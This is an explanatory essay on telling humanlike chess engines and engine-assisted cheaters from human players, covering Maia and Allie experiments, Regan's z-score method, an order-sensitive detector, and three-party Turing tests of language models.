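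Newer programs have surpassed the 2020 figures. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) introduced Allie, which processes a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes text. They tested it on 884,049 positions from blitz games, in which each player has a few minutes for the whole game. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used the same positions to test Maia-3 in *Chessformer*, so we can compare several generations of programs directly.

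| Program | Human moves matched |
|---|---|
| Maia, using the version closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Allie without search | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 57.1% |

OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a general language model not designed for chess, matched 53.7 percent. Accuracy also varies with the player's rating. In a separate check on slower games in *Matilda* (2026), the largest Maia-3 model matched 52.1 percent for players rated 900 to 1200 and 61.2 percent for those rated 2500 to 2800.

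A score of 57 percent is better than it may sound, because people choose different moves in the same position and no program could get close to 100 percent. Suppose that 60 percent of players would recapture with a pawn and 40 percent with a knight. A program that always recaptures with the pawn scores 60 percent, the best possible result. A program that chooses each move exactly as often as people do imitates them perfectly but scores only 52 percent ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). Move-matching accuracy therefore measures how well a program predicts people, and we need experiments with judges to find out whether it can pass for a person.

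### Eight games against an unknown opponent

Eisma and colleagues ran such an experiment with 24 chess players. Each played eight blitz games, two against each of four opponents:

- a human with a rating of about 1136 on Lichess's blitz scale
- the version of Maia trained on players rated around 1100
- Stockfish at skill level 4 out of 20
- Stockfish at full strength

The participants had an average rating of 1564 and ranged in age from 14 to 59. Most played often against people but only a few times a year against engines. Each faced the four opponents in a different order, so that every possible order was used. Their task was to identify the opponent, and winning did not matter. They thought aloud as they played and gave their verdict after each game.

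The researchers removed several clues that had little to do with how an opponent plays in the middle of a game. Participants took over at move ten, in positions that Stockfish rated roughly equal, rather than playing from the usual starting position. In *Assessing perceived Humanness of Artificial Intelligence in Chess*, the master's thesis behind the study, Koerts (2024) explains that strong engines follow well-known openings exactly, while weak ones may open in ways that no decent player would. The researchers also avoided positions full of immediate threats and captures, where an engine's ability to calculate would show quickly.

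Timing could also reveal an engine, since a strong one can find the best move in a complicated position in under a second. All four opponents therefore took about 10 seconds over every move, and the participants knew this in advance. The rule made the human's play less natural, because people usually recapture a piece quickly and think longer about a difficult choice. With five minutes on the clock, the opponent also ran out of time after about 30 moves.

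Eisma and colleagues report how often participants thought each opponent was an engine. They do not give $d'$, detection theory's measure of sensitivity, but we can calculate it by pooling all participants' verdicts and counting "engine" verdicts on the human opponent as false alarms.

| Opponent | "Engine" verdicts out of 48 | Share | Pooled $d'$ against the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 14 | 29% | – |
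| Maia | 15 | 31% | 0.06 |
| Weakened Stockfish | 30 | 63% | 0.87 |
| Full Stockfish | 36 | 75% | 1.22 |

For Maia, the calculation is $z(15/48) - z(14/48)$, or $-0.49 + 0.55$. Participants called Maia an engine in 15 of 48 games and called the human an engine in 14 of 48. They were right in 49 of the 96 games, about as often as they would have been by chance.

With only 48 verdicts on each opponent, these estimates are imprecise. If we treat the verdicts as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for Maia's $d'$ is about −0.5 to 0.6. The intervals for weakened and full Stockfish are about 0.3 to 1.4 and 0.7 to 1.8. So the participants could clearly tell both versions of Stockfish from the human, but the difference between the two versions may be due to chance, and Maia may be somewhat detectable. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because each participant gave two verdicts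 on each opponent. Pooling the verdicts also tends to lower $d'$ slightly when participants differ in how readily they say "engine".

Across 192 games, the participants were right 115 times, or 60 percent. They would have done better by saying "engine" every time, because three quarters of the opponents were engines, but they said it in only 95 games, about half. They had been told not to expect equal numbers of humans and engines, but not the actual proportion. Their low accuracy came partly from saying "engine" too rarely for this mix of opponents.

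### How players explained their verdicts

After each game, participants could write down what had given the opponent away. Eisma and colleagues grouped the 124 available comments by opponent and verdict, then had GPT-4o, a language model, summarize them without telling it who the opponent was. They hoped this would keep them from reading their own expectations into the comments. The summaries are only a rough guide, because participants left no usable comment on about a third of the games.

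Participants who correctly identified full Stockfish wrote about complex tactics and about obvious captures it had passed up. Those who thought Maia was human mentioned pieces it had given away and checkmates it had missed. Participants complained about weakened Stockfish's cold calculation and moves with no apparent purpose. They used words such as "strange", "weird" and "odd" more often while playing it than any other opponent. This suggests that its mistakes looked different from ordinary human ones, although it still got 18 "human" verdicts.

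Participants often drew opposite conclusions from the same kind of mistake, depending on what they believed machines do. Some thought weakened Stockfish was an engine because it had missed an obvious checkmate, while others thought it was human because a computer would have seen the checkmate. The human opponent's simple mistakes persuaded most participants that they were playing a person, but a few attributed them to a low-level engine.

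The standard model of detection works poorly when judges interpret the same evidence in opposite ways, because it assumes that more of a given kind of evidence always makes the signal more likely, as a deeper scowl makes anger more likely. If half the judges treat blunders as a sign of a machine and half as a sign of a person, their verdicts can cancel out and give a pooled $d'$ near zero. A low $d'$ therefore doesn't prove that the judges saw no difference.

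Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. They did not realize that they were guessing about Maia. On average, they felt about as sure of their verdicts on Maia as of those on the human and weakened Stockfish, and only slightly surer about full Stockfish.

### Were stronger players easier to fool?

Stronger participants tended to identify full Stockfish more often, but they also tended to mistake Maia for a human more often. The correlation between a participant's rating and calling Maia human was 0.38, which is not statistically significant with only 24 participants (95 percent confidence interval about −0.03 to 0.68).

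Eisma and colleagues suggest that stronger players were better at recognizing humanlike moves but did not realize that an engine could produce them. If so, their expertise misled them. They had learned to treat humanlike moves as a sign of a human player, which is reliable with ordinary engines but not with Maia, an engine built to play like a human.

The results count against a simpler explanation, that stronger players found Maia weak and took weakness as a sign of a human. Stronger players did rate Maia's play as significantly weaker ($r = -0.54$), but they also rated the human's play as weaker ($r = -0.43$) and were no more likely to call the human a human. If anything, they were slightly less likely to ($r = -0.12$). Correlations from 24 people are too imprecise to settle the question.

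### Strength or style?

A bigger problem is that the opponents differed in strength as well as style. The participants mostly beat the human and Maia, often lost to weakened Stockfish, and almost always lost to full Stockfish. A participant who ignored style and said "engine" after every loss would have produced much the same pattern of verdicts.

Full Stockfish plays better than any human, so its strength is good evidence that it is a machine. The Stockfish project's guide says that rating the engine on a human scale has become almost impossible, because a person would need to win or draw at least a few games against it. A participant who loses badly to it has good reason to call it an engine, even if no particular move looked suspicious.

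The result for weakened Stockfish is harder to interpret because this version was slightly stronger than the participants and much stronger than the human opponent. Koerts writes that the opponents should have been about equal in skill for a fair comparison. The engine's $d'$ of 0.87 therefore combines the effects of strength and style. The greater number of remarks about strange moves suggests that style contributed, but we can't say how much. An engine weakened to 1100 in the same way might have passed as human more often because it lost, or less often because it would have made more senseless mistakes.

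The comparison between Maia and the human is the cleanest, since their ratings were within about 40 points of each other. Players like these, starting from quiet positions and without timing information, probably could not reliably tell this version of Maia from this particular person. Eisma and colleagues used the same human in every game, so the result might have been different with an opponent who had a more distinctive style.

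The experiment would be easy to improve. Eisma and colleagues recommend using players, engines and human opponents with similar ratings. Researchers could also recruit a larger sample online. The Maia team's website, Maia Chess, already has a game called Bot-or-Not, in which people guess which player in a chess game was the bot.

### Looking for engine help in a human's game

Chess cheaters are harder to detect because they choose most of the moves themselves and use an engine for only some. David Smerdon, a grandmaster and economist at the University of Queensland, and his student Jordan von Hippel ran two experiments on how well people detect such cheating. *The Intricacies of Detecting Chess Cheaters*, by von Hippel, describes the designs. The main results come from a podcast interview with Smerdon, which PedroPinhata summarized in *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters,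 Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals*. No full paper seems to have appeared, so several useful figures are missing.

The first experiment was an online tournament in which eight players met each other twice, for a total of 56 games. Before each round, the researchers secretly assigned some players to cheat. During the game, they sent these players suggestions from the chess engine Stockfish at moments they judged critical. The cheaters could ignore a suggestion, and sometimes did to avoid suspicion.

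After the tournament, players could accuse any of their opponents of cheating. They gained a point for each correct accusation and lost a point for each false one, and a cheater who was caught lost a point and a half. The prize money depended on the final scores, so players had good reason to accuse an opponent only when they thought that opponent had more likely than not cheated.

Of the accusations they made, 69 percent were correct. Smerdon compared this with 50 percent for chance and called it better than chance, but "not a whole lot better". That comparison is right only if half of the opponents were cheating. The figure is a precision, meaning the share of reported signals that are real, and precision depends on the base rate. If $p$ is the share of cheaters, $H$ the share of cheaters whom players accuse, and $F$ the share of honest opponents whom they accuse, then

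$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{H}{F}.$$

Neither account gives $p$, but von Hippel says that for the second experiment the researchers selected 72 of the 112 views of these games, counting each player's side as one view, to balance cheating and honest play. If this means 36 of each, the share of cheaters in the tournament could have been from 32 to 68 percent. At 32 percent, a precision of 69 percent would mean that players were 4.7 times as likely to accuse a cheater as an honest opponent. At 68 percent, they would have been only 1.05 times as likely, so an accusation would have been almost no evidence of cheating.

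If half the opponents cheated, players were 2.2 times as likely to accuse a cheater as an honest opponent. Where only 2 percent of opponents cheat, about 4 percent of the same players' accusations would be correct.

The best predictor of a cheating accusation was how many blunders the accuser had made, whether or not the opponent was cheating. Neither the number of engine moves the opponent played nor the gap in ratings made an accusation more likely. Smerdon suspects that people look for someone else to blame for their own bad play.

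Suspicion may have caused blunders as well as resulted from them. Players who believed they were facing a cheater performed worse, both in that game and in the rest of the tournament, and many described feeling powerless. In either case, the players were responding partly to their own state of mind, which was weak evidence about the opponent.

The engine's moves improved the cheaters' games, but the cheaters played worse than usual when they chose their own moves. Smerdon says they were distracted and felt guilty. A judge would therefore have been wrong to expect a cheater to play well throughout.

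### Seven games and a coin

For the second experiment, Smerdon and von Hippel turned the tournament games into an online survey. Each participant saw seven games and had to say whether one of the players had cheated. Smerdon, posting as smurfo, explained in the invitation, *Can You Catch A Chess Cheater?*, that participants would get the moves, a graph of the engine's evaluation and the time spent on each move. They also saw the players' approximate ratings and could analyze the games with their own engine.

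Average accuracy was around 54 percent. Stronger players did somewhat better, but years of experience made more difference. Those who had played for over ten years reached 58 percent. Fabiano Caruana, one of the world's best players, got three out of seven right. If we assume that cheating and honest games were equally common and that participants didn't favor either answer, 54 percent corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.2 and 58 percent to about 0.4.

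The tournament's 69 percent and the survey's 54 percent measure different things, so they don't show that people did better in the tournament. Survey participants had to judge every game, and the 54 percent includes the honest games they correctly left alone. The 69 percent is the precision of the tournament players' accusations. Because players chose whom to accuse, it leaves out every cheater they missed. Someone who made a single correct accusation would have a precision of 100 percent, even if ten other opponents had cheated. To compare the two experiments, we would need the hit and false-alarm rates from both. Von Hippel planned to analyze these rates separately for the survey.

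The survey's leaderboard is also a poor measure of skill. Smerdon's invitation promised to name the top scorers the "world's best chess cheat detectors", and 45 people got all seven games right. But someone who guesses has a 1 in 128 chance of a perfect score. Von Hippel reports over 10,000 participants, and if they had all guessed, we would expect about 78 perfect scores. PedroPinhata mentions more than 4,000 people who took the test and verified their rating, and if they had all guessed, we would expect about 31. The 45 winners may include some very good detectors, but seven games are too few to identify them.

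Smerdon considers the survey an especially hard test because the seven games were unrelated and participants could not follow one player over time. Cheaters also took only some of their moves from an engine. In the study by Eisma and colleagues, an engine chose either all of a player's moves or none of them. That difference alone could explain why their participants detected full Stockfish much more often than Smerdon's participants detected cheaters.

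A smaller Spanish experiment shows how much suspicion can depend on expectations. Sánchez García and Laiz Ibáñez, in *Cheating in Online Chess (Part 1)*, assigned 24 strong players to three groups. One group played unaided, another could use an engine throughout, and a third could ask for help up to three times a game. No player knew which group their opponent belonged to.

In interviews after the games, only one player in the unaided group suspected the opponent of using an engine. The unaided players assumed that a university experiment would treat everyone alike and would not deceive them. Players with an engine also assumed equal treatment, so they thought the opponent might have one too, and they suspected their unaided opponents more than those opponents suspected them. Both groups estimated the base rate of engine use from their own situation, and both got it wrong. These findings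 are preliminary and come from interviews, without hit or false-alarm rates, but they suggest that an imitation test can give quite different results depending on what the organizers tell the judges beforehand.

### Faults that ordinary games rarely expose

None of these experiments asked players to find an opponent's weaknesses, and a program can closely resemble humans while having serious ones. The best evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who had several versions of Allie and Maia play 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The version of Allie without search, which was set to play at each opponent's level, was about even with players rated below 2100 but scored only 11 percent against those rated above 2400. Maia scored 12.5 percent against the same group, although its strongest version had learned only from players rated around 1900. Both programs lost pieces in ways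 that strong players do not.

Zhang and colleagues then gave Allie a limited search that went deeper in positions where a person would be expected to think longer. Against opponents rated about 2500, its performance rating rose from 2136 to 2528. With that 392-point gap, the stronger version would be expected to score about 0.9 points per game against the weaker one. But overall move-matching accuracy rose only from 55.7 to 55.9 percent.

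Most moves in a game probably require little calculation, so both versions can choose what a person would choose. The few moves that require more can decide the result, but they hardly affect an average over hundreds of thousands of positions. The search did improve move-matching for players rated 2300 and above, but the overall average hid this too.

People who played Allie often praised it as humanlike, and one liked that it made "human mistakes". But they all knew it was a bot, and Zhang and colleagues say a proper Turing test, in which players don't know what they are facing, is still needed. Such a test might also miss the weakness if the judges were average players. Participants in the study by Eisma and colleagues expected people to blunder, so losing a piece usually helped Maia pass as human.

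A program can also differ from humans without playing worse. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) studied play under time pressure by training two nearly identical models, only one of which received information about the clock. When players had less than 5 percent of their time left, the blunder rate was 11.6 percent for people, 11.4 percent for the model with the clock, and 9.5 percent for the model without it. The model without the clock also predicted that people would take 3.1 seconds over a move, when they actually took 1.2.

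A bot that used the second model would therefore play too well and too slowly when time was short. Dziwniel and Lu expect the slow moves to reveal that it is a bot, although they have not tested this with players. Maia's developers had excluded positions played with little time left from its training. The 10-second rule in the experiment by Eisma and colleagues would have hidden the difference in timing. Noticing that difference would have helped a judge identify the machine without revealing a fault in it.

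The choice of positions also limits what we can learn about faults. Maia played 48 games in that experiment, all from balanced and fairly quiet positions. A failure that appeared in one game out of 100 would have a 62 percent chance of not appearing in any of them. After each game, participants answered questions about how humanlike and how strong the opponent seemed and which moves had revealed its nature, but not about its weaknesses. If the failure produced a bad enough blunder, a participant might well have taken it as a sign that the opponent was human.

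## Statistical detection of engine moves in chess

A person judging a single game has only a few dozen moves to go on, but a computer can compare every move from a tournament, or from a whole year of play, with a strong engine's choices. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) relies on a method developed by Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an international master, the rank below grandmaster. FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) approve no other method for statistical judgments about cheating.

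### From engine values to a z-score

Regan tests whether a player chose the engine's top-ranked moves more often than an honest player with the same rating would in the same positions. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) set out the original model. An engine first values each legal move in hundredths of a pawn. By choosing a move, the player loses the difference between its value and the best move's value. Most players will find a move that is far better than the rest. If five moves are almost equally good, each has about a 20 percent chance of being played, and a player who picks the engine's third-ranked move has hardly made a mistake.

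The model turns these losses into probabilities. Let $\delta_i$ be the loss from move $i$, scaled down when one side is already well ahead, and let $p_0$ be the probability of the best move. Then

$$p_i = p_0^{\,a_i}, \qquad a_i = e^{(\delta_i/s)^c}.$$

The best move has a loss of zero, so its exponent is 1. Worse moves have larger exponents and therefore lower probabilities. The probabilities must add up to 1, which determines $p_0$.

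The numbers $s$ and $c$ describe the player. A small $s$ means that the player notices small differences in value, and a large $c$ means that the player rarely makes big mistakes. Regan and Haworth estimated both at every hundred rating points from 1600 to 2700, using tournament games between players of nearly equal rating. We can use their estimates to work out what players would do in an even position with three legal moves.

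| Move | Loss | Player rated 1600 | Player rated 2700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | none | 64.6% | 74.3% |
| Second | 0.2 pawns | 29.2% | 25.5% |
| Third | 1 pawn | 6.1% | 0.2% |

The stronger player is only somewhat more likely to find the best move, but the weaker one is almost 30 times as likely to lose a pawn. Over whole sets of games, the model's predictions of how often players would match the engine were close to the actual rates. For players rated 2700, it predicted 56.2 percent of moves, and the actual rate was 56.3 percent. For players rated 1600, it predicted 44.0 percent, and the actual rate was 42.9 percent.

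Regan has since refined the model, but it still uses almost nothing except the engine's values and the player's skill (Regan, 2024, *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*). It has no information about who won or whether a move looked strange, the things that swayed human judges.

The last step is to compare expected and observed matches. If $p_t$ is the probability that the player finds the engine's first choice on move $t$, the expected number of matches is the sum of these probabilities. With $M$ observed matches, the z-score is

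$$z = \frac{M - \sum_t p_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t p_t(1-p_t)}}.$$

The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how much the number of matches typically varies by chance. Over 100 moves with a 50 percent chance each, we expect 50 matches with a standard deviation of 5, so a player with 70 matches has a z-score of 4. This calculation treats the moves as independent, but several moves in a row often belong to one plan. Regan and Biswas allow for this in *Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play* by widening the standard deviation by 15 percent, which would lower this player's z-score to about 3.5. FIDE combines the match count with two other tests for its official judgments, one of which measures how much value the player's moves lost.

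Hans Niemann's win over Magnus Carlsen in 2022 shows why the expected number matters. Niemann matched the engine on 71 percent of moves, about 10 points more than a player of Carlsen's class usually would, which could easily have looked suspicious on its own. But Regan told The Spectrum, the University at Buffalo's student newspaper, that the model had predicted 69 percent for that game because many positions had one obviously best move.

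### What a z-score of 4 means

An honest player has about a 1 in 31,574 chance of getting a z-score of 4 or more. Regan (2022), in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, warns that this is not the chance that a player with such a score is innocent. The chance of innocence also depends on how many players were tested and how common cheating is.

Regan (2025) reports in *Arbiters Corner April 2025* that FIDE's prize-giving events produce nearly 100,000 player records a year. Even if every player were honest, we would expect some very high scores.

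| z-score of at least | Chance for one honest record | Expected among 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 2,275 |
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 135 |
| 4 | 1 in 31,574 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.03 |

Regan estimates that between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 players cheat in person. At the lower rate, 100,000 records would include 10 cheaters. Even if all 10 scored above 4, about 3 of the 13 players with such scores would be honest. Regan puts the online rate at 1 to 2 percent, so the same score is much stronger evidence there. FIDE therefore presumes that a player cheated if they score above 4.25 online or above 5 in person, and the player then has to prove their innocence.

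For online chess with 2 percent cheaters, Regan gives odds of 600 to 1 that a player with a z-score of 4 cheated. If the test caught only a tenth of cheaters, the odds would fall to about 60 to 1, assuming the z-scores are properly calibrated, because honest players would still reach 4 just as often. Regan may be too optimistic in arguing that the odds would stay the same because honest players would also be less likely to get such a score.

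Regan starts with a quick screening test, which compares players with the average for their rating and ignores how difficult their positions were. In 2023 it gave the equivalent of a z-score of 5 to a player rated in the 1400s who scored only 4 points out of 9. A high screening score can lead to the full test, which takes hours of computing per game. Most often, the full test shows that the positions were easier than usual, and the score falls.

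Other evidence of cheating can make a lower z-score convincing. In the Los Angeles Times interview *A top expert on chess cheating explains*, Regan compares high scores to holes in one. If thousands of golfers tee off, a few will get one by luck. But if someone had marked 10 of 5,000 golfers beforehand and one of those 10 got a hole in one, that would be surprising. A player found with a phone is like one of the marked golfers, and FIDE accepts a z-score of 2.5 in support of such evidence.

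People may accuse innocent players when they ignore how many chances a coincidence had to occur. In 2023 the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik suggested that Hikaru Nakamura's score of 45.5 points from 46 online games was too improbable to be honest. Turk and Polson, in *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026), call this reasoning the prosecutor's fallacy, which treats a rare result as proof of guilt. Chess.com examined Nakamura's games and found no cheating. FIDE also punishes unfounded accusations, and it banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, over public statements about several other players (ChessBase, *FIDE Ethics & Disciplinary Commission issues a decision*, 2026).

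### Why many games reveal more than one

Suppose a player would normally match the engine on half of all moves, but with occasional help matches it on 60 percent. In a game with 25 counted moves, the help adds 2.5 matches on average, and the standard deviation is also 2.5, so the average z-score is only 1, which is ordinary. Over 16 such games, the help adds 40 matches on average and the standard deviation is 10, so the average z-score is 4. The z-score rises because the extra matches grow in proportion to the number of moves, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

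Pooling many games gives a statistical test a large advantage over someone who sees only one. Regan and Biswas estimate that a professional's 50 games in a year might contain 1,500 significant decisions. Over that many moves, matching the engine 5 percentage points more often than expected gives a z-score of 3.9, but a spectator would not notice a difference of about one move per game.

But a long record can make an innocent difference look suspicious. Regan's expected match rate rises from 39 percent for players rated 1400 to 61 percent for those rated 2800, so 5 percentage points correspond to roughly 320 rating points. A junior whose rating lagged their strength by that much would get the same z-score as the cheater. This was a practical problem during the pandemic, when official ratings were frozen and Regan had to estimate how much young players had improved.

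The test also detects only play that is too good. If a cheater used a program that chose each move exactly as often as honest players at the cheater's rating do, the expected z-score would be zero. Maia was built to do something close to this. So a normal z-score isn't evidence that a person chose the moves.

### What the total leaves out

The z-score accounts for the difficulty of each position but then adds the results together. For example, a player might face 20 easy positions, where the model gives them an 80 percent chance of matching the engine, and 20 hard ones, where the chance is 40 percent.

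| | Matches in 20 easy positions | Matches in 20 hard positions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Honest player | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Assisted player | 10 | 14 | 24 |

Both players have an overall z-score of zero, but the assisted player's score would be 2.7 if only the hard positions were counted. This pattern is odd because the assisted player makes fewer mistakes in harder positions, whereas honest players make more.

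A cheater might create such a pattern deliberately by playing badly in easy positions, but it could also happen by accident. In Smerdon and von Hippel's tournament, cheaters played worse than usual when they chose their own moves, which would bring their average back toward normal.

Turk and Polson prove more generally that if we keep a game's positions fixed but rearrange which of them got the good and bad moves, the average loss, the match rate and Regan's z-score all stay exactly the same. No amount of data would therefore make it possible to distinguish the two patterns from these totals. The rearrangement is a mathematical exercise, since a forced recapture doesn't offer the same opportunities for error as a complicated attack.

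An investigator could calculate separate z-scores for easy and hard positions, but would need stricter thresholds because each additional test gives honest players another chance of an unusual result.

### Using the order of the moves

Turk and Polson use the order of the moves instead. Imagine a graph with the difficulty of the position on one axis and the quality of the move on the other. We mark a point for each of the player's moves and connect the points in order. If quality tends to rise just after difficulty does, the line circles in one direction. The measure is the area it sweeps out, which counts as positive in that direction and negative in the other. With $c_t$ for difficulty and $q_t$ for quality, it is

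$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \left(c_{t-1}q_t - c_t q_{t-1}\right).$$

For a small example, give hard positions and good moves a 1, and easy positions and bad moves a 0.

| Move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Honest player's quality | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Assisted player's quality | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both players make four good moves out of six. In this example, each good move right after a hard position adds one half to the area, and each good move right before one subtracts one half. The honest player fails only in the two hard positions and has an area of 0. The assisted player gets both hard positions right, makes mistakes just before them, and has an area of 1.

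The moves in the hard positions don't count in this example. If the assisted player made the two mistakes right after the hard positions instead, the area would be −1, even though the player had solved both. The measure depends on when accuracy rises relative to difficulty, and would miss a player who was just more accurate in hard positions. Turk and Polson assume that engine help arrives one move after a position becomes difficult, but a player who checked a phone in a hard position would more naturally play the engine's move at once.

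The full detector combines six areas, calculated from difficulty, quality, the running number of engine matches and the move number. The area between difficulty and the number of matches could respond to engine help on the same move. But in the main simulation, the area between difficulty and quality alone did almost as well as all six, so the results depend heavily on the assumed delay.

### What the simulations found

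Turk and Polson tested the detector only on synthetic data. They generated sequences of numbers to represent difficulty and quality in 40-move games, and built the delay into the simulated cheaters' play. The tests measured how well the detector finds cheaters who behave as assumed, but not how many real cheaters behave that way.

They report accuracy as the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the detector's criterion moves from strict to lenient. Equivalently, the AUC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen assisted game a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest game. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

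When an engine chose 20 of the simulated cheaters' 40 moves, the AUC for a single game was 0.78, which corresponds to a $d'$ of about 1.1 under the standard model of detection. One game was therefore still far from conclusive.

Turk and Polson then combined evidence across games. The evidence starts at 1, and each game multiplies it by a factor that is above 1 if the game looks suspicious and below 1 if it looks ordinary. In one simulated match, two very unusual games each multiplied the evidence by almost 18, while most of the others reduced it. The detector flags a player when the evidence reaches 100. If the factors are properly calibrated, an honest player has at most a 1 percent chance of being flagged, however long the monitoring continues.

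| Assisted moves per game of 40 | Cheaters flagged within 40 games |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | almost none |
| 8 | 15% |
| 12 | 79% |
| 20 | 100% |

Turk and Polson stress that a player whom the detector never flags may still have cheated. The 1 percent limit applies to each player separately, so an organizer who monitored 5,000 honest players could falsely flag up to 50 of them. A large competition would therefore need a higher threshold.

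Another simulation rearranged the moves in artificial games that had the same average accuracy as Carlsen's. The original and rearranged games both had an average loss of 4.27 hundredths of a pawn, an engine-match rate of 47.2 percent and a z-score of −1.05. Regan's z-score therefore performed no better than chance, while the order-sensitive detector had an AUC of 0.75. Over 40 games, the detector flagged 61 percent of the simulated cheaters.

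The order-sensitive detector is also weak against some kinds of cheating. Turk and Polson also simulated cheaters who got a little help on every move, and compared three detectors by their AUC for a single game.

| Detector | A little help on every move | Rearranged good moves |
|---|---|---|
| Averages only | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Order only | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Combining the detectors is clearly the best choice in this comparison. But the order-sensitive detector's AUC for rearranged games was 0.95 here and 0.75 in the previous comparison, so the figures seem to depend a good deal on how the simulation is set up.

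### How much a few engine moves help

The detector's weakness against occasional help matters much only if such help noticeably affects results. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, tested this by having two copies of Stockfish play each other, both weakened to a rating of 1500. During each game, a much stronger version, rated 3190, could choose a limited number of White's moves. Each average came from a million games.

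Without help, White averaged 0.51 points, slightly over half because White moves first. Help on one randomly chosen move made almost no difference, and help on five random moves raised the average only to 0.585. Help on most moves gained little because the weak engine would have played well anyway or its mistake would not have mattered much.

Timing made a large difference. Under Keren's simpler rule, the helper stepped in when its move would raise White's expected score by at least about 0.2 points over the moves the weak engine was likely to play. One move chosen this way raised the average to 0.66. A better rule compared the benefit of helping now with the expected benefit of waiting. With this rule, one move raised the average to 0.71 and two raised it to 0.82. By the Elo formula, these gains are equivalent to adding about 140 and 255 rating points.

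The gain would probably be smaller for people. In Lichess games between players rated about 1500, those who reached a good position went on to win less often than the engines did. Keren makes a rough correction for this by subtracting 0.08, which gives an estimate of 0.63 for one well-timed move. A weakened engine also makes different mistakes from a person, so the best moments to help may differ. And the helper watched every move, whereas a player acting alone would have to recognize the critical moment.

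Even so, one or two assisted moves per game can matter a lot, and Turk and Polson's detector became useful only well above that level. Regan's total could still reveal such help over enough games. If two assisted moves per game each added one match, and the player otherwise matched the engine on half of 40 moves, the average z-score would reach 4 after 40 games. With one assisted move per game, it would take 160 games. If the player also made one or two extra mistakes in easy positions each game, the total might never reveal the help.

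### Equal averages and hard cases

The same problem can arise whenever an average combines easy and hard cases. Regan and Biswas compare their model to exam scoring, where two students can get the same mark by answering different questions correctly. In the example with 40 positions, both players matched the engine 60 percent of the time, but their rates were equal only for that mix of easy and hard positions. If 80 percent of the positions were hard, the honest player's rate would fall to 48 percent and the assisted player's would rise to 66 percent.

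An AI system could have the opposite pattern from the assisted player. It might get all 20 easy cases right but only 4 of the 20 hard ones, and still match the total of a person who got 16 easy cases and 8 hard ones right. Someone who compared only the totals would conclude that the system was as good as the person, although it succeeded half as often on the hard cases.

The analogy with cheating is limited because cheating investigators look for more skill than a player should have, while people who evaluate AI systems need to find a hidden lack of skill. A z-score far below zero would not interest a cheating investigator, but a similar result on one group of cases could show an evaluator where a system fails.

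For many tasks, evaluators also have no equivalent of the engine that grades every chess move. They have to choose their test cases, whereas someone investigating cheating has a record of the games in question. A machine may fail on cases that people find easy, so an evaluator who checked only the cases that people find hard would overlook mistakes like weakened Stockfish's, some of which a beginner would avoid.

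## Conversation tests and what makes a machine pass for human

People mostly go by impressions when judging whether they are chatting with a machine. Turing imagined interrogators who would ask about arithmetic, chess and poetry. Judges in recent tests have usually made small talk instead, and programs have convinced them more by their manner than by their knowledge.

### The three-party test

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gives the full results of the pair's five-minute test and adds a longer version. Each judge used a split screen to message two hidden witnesses at once, a person and a program. Over 1,023 games, 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants took turns as judges and human witnesses. A typical conversation had eight messages, so the judge could ask each witness roughly four questions.

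Three of the programs were language models: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. The fourth was ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that matches keywords and fills in stock replies. ELIZA served as a check on the judges, because a pass would mean little if they couldn't catch a program that simple. Jones and Bergen ran GPT-4.5 and LLaMa with and without instructions to play a character, or persona. A program's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picked it as the human.

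| Program | Students | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

In this design, the judge has to call exactly one witness human, so a program can't pass just because judges are reluctant to call anyone a machine. That can happen when judges meet one witness at a time, as they did in Jones and Bergen's (2024) *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. Those judges called GPT-4 human in 54 percent of games, not significantly different from 50 percent, but they called real people human in 67 percent. If we count "AI" verdicts on real people as false alarms, $d'$ for GPT-4 is about 0.34. So the judges could tell GPT-4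 from a person, though not well, and the title overstates the result.

GPT-4.5 won 73 percent of its games, well above the 50 percent expected by chance, so the judges did distinguish it from people but misread the difference. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each witness with their own idea of a person, which a program can fit better than a real person does. They add that some people seem more human than others, so even two human witnesses might not split the verdicts evenly. LLaMa's win rate of 56 percent is closer to an even split, but it averages two groups of judges who leaned in opposite directions.

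### One model, two verdicts

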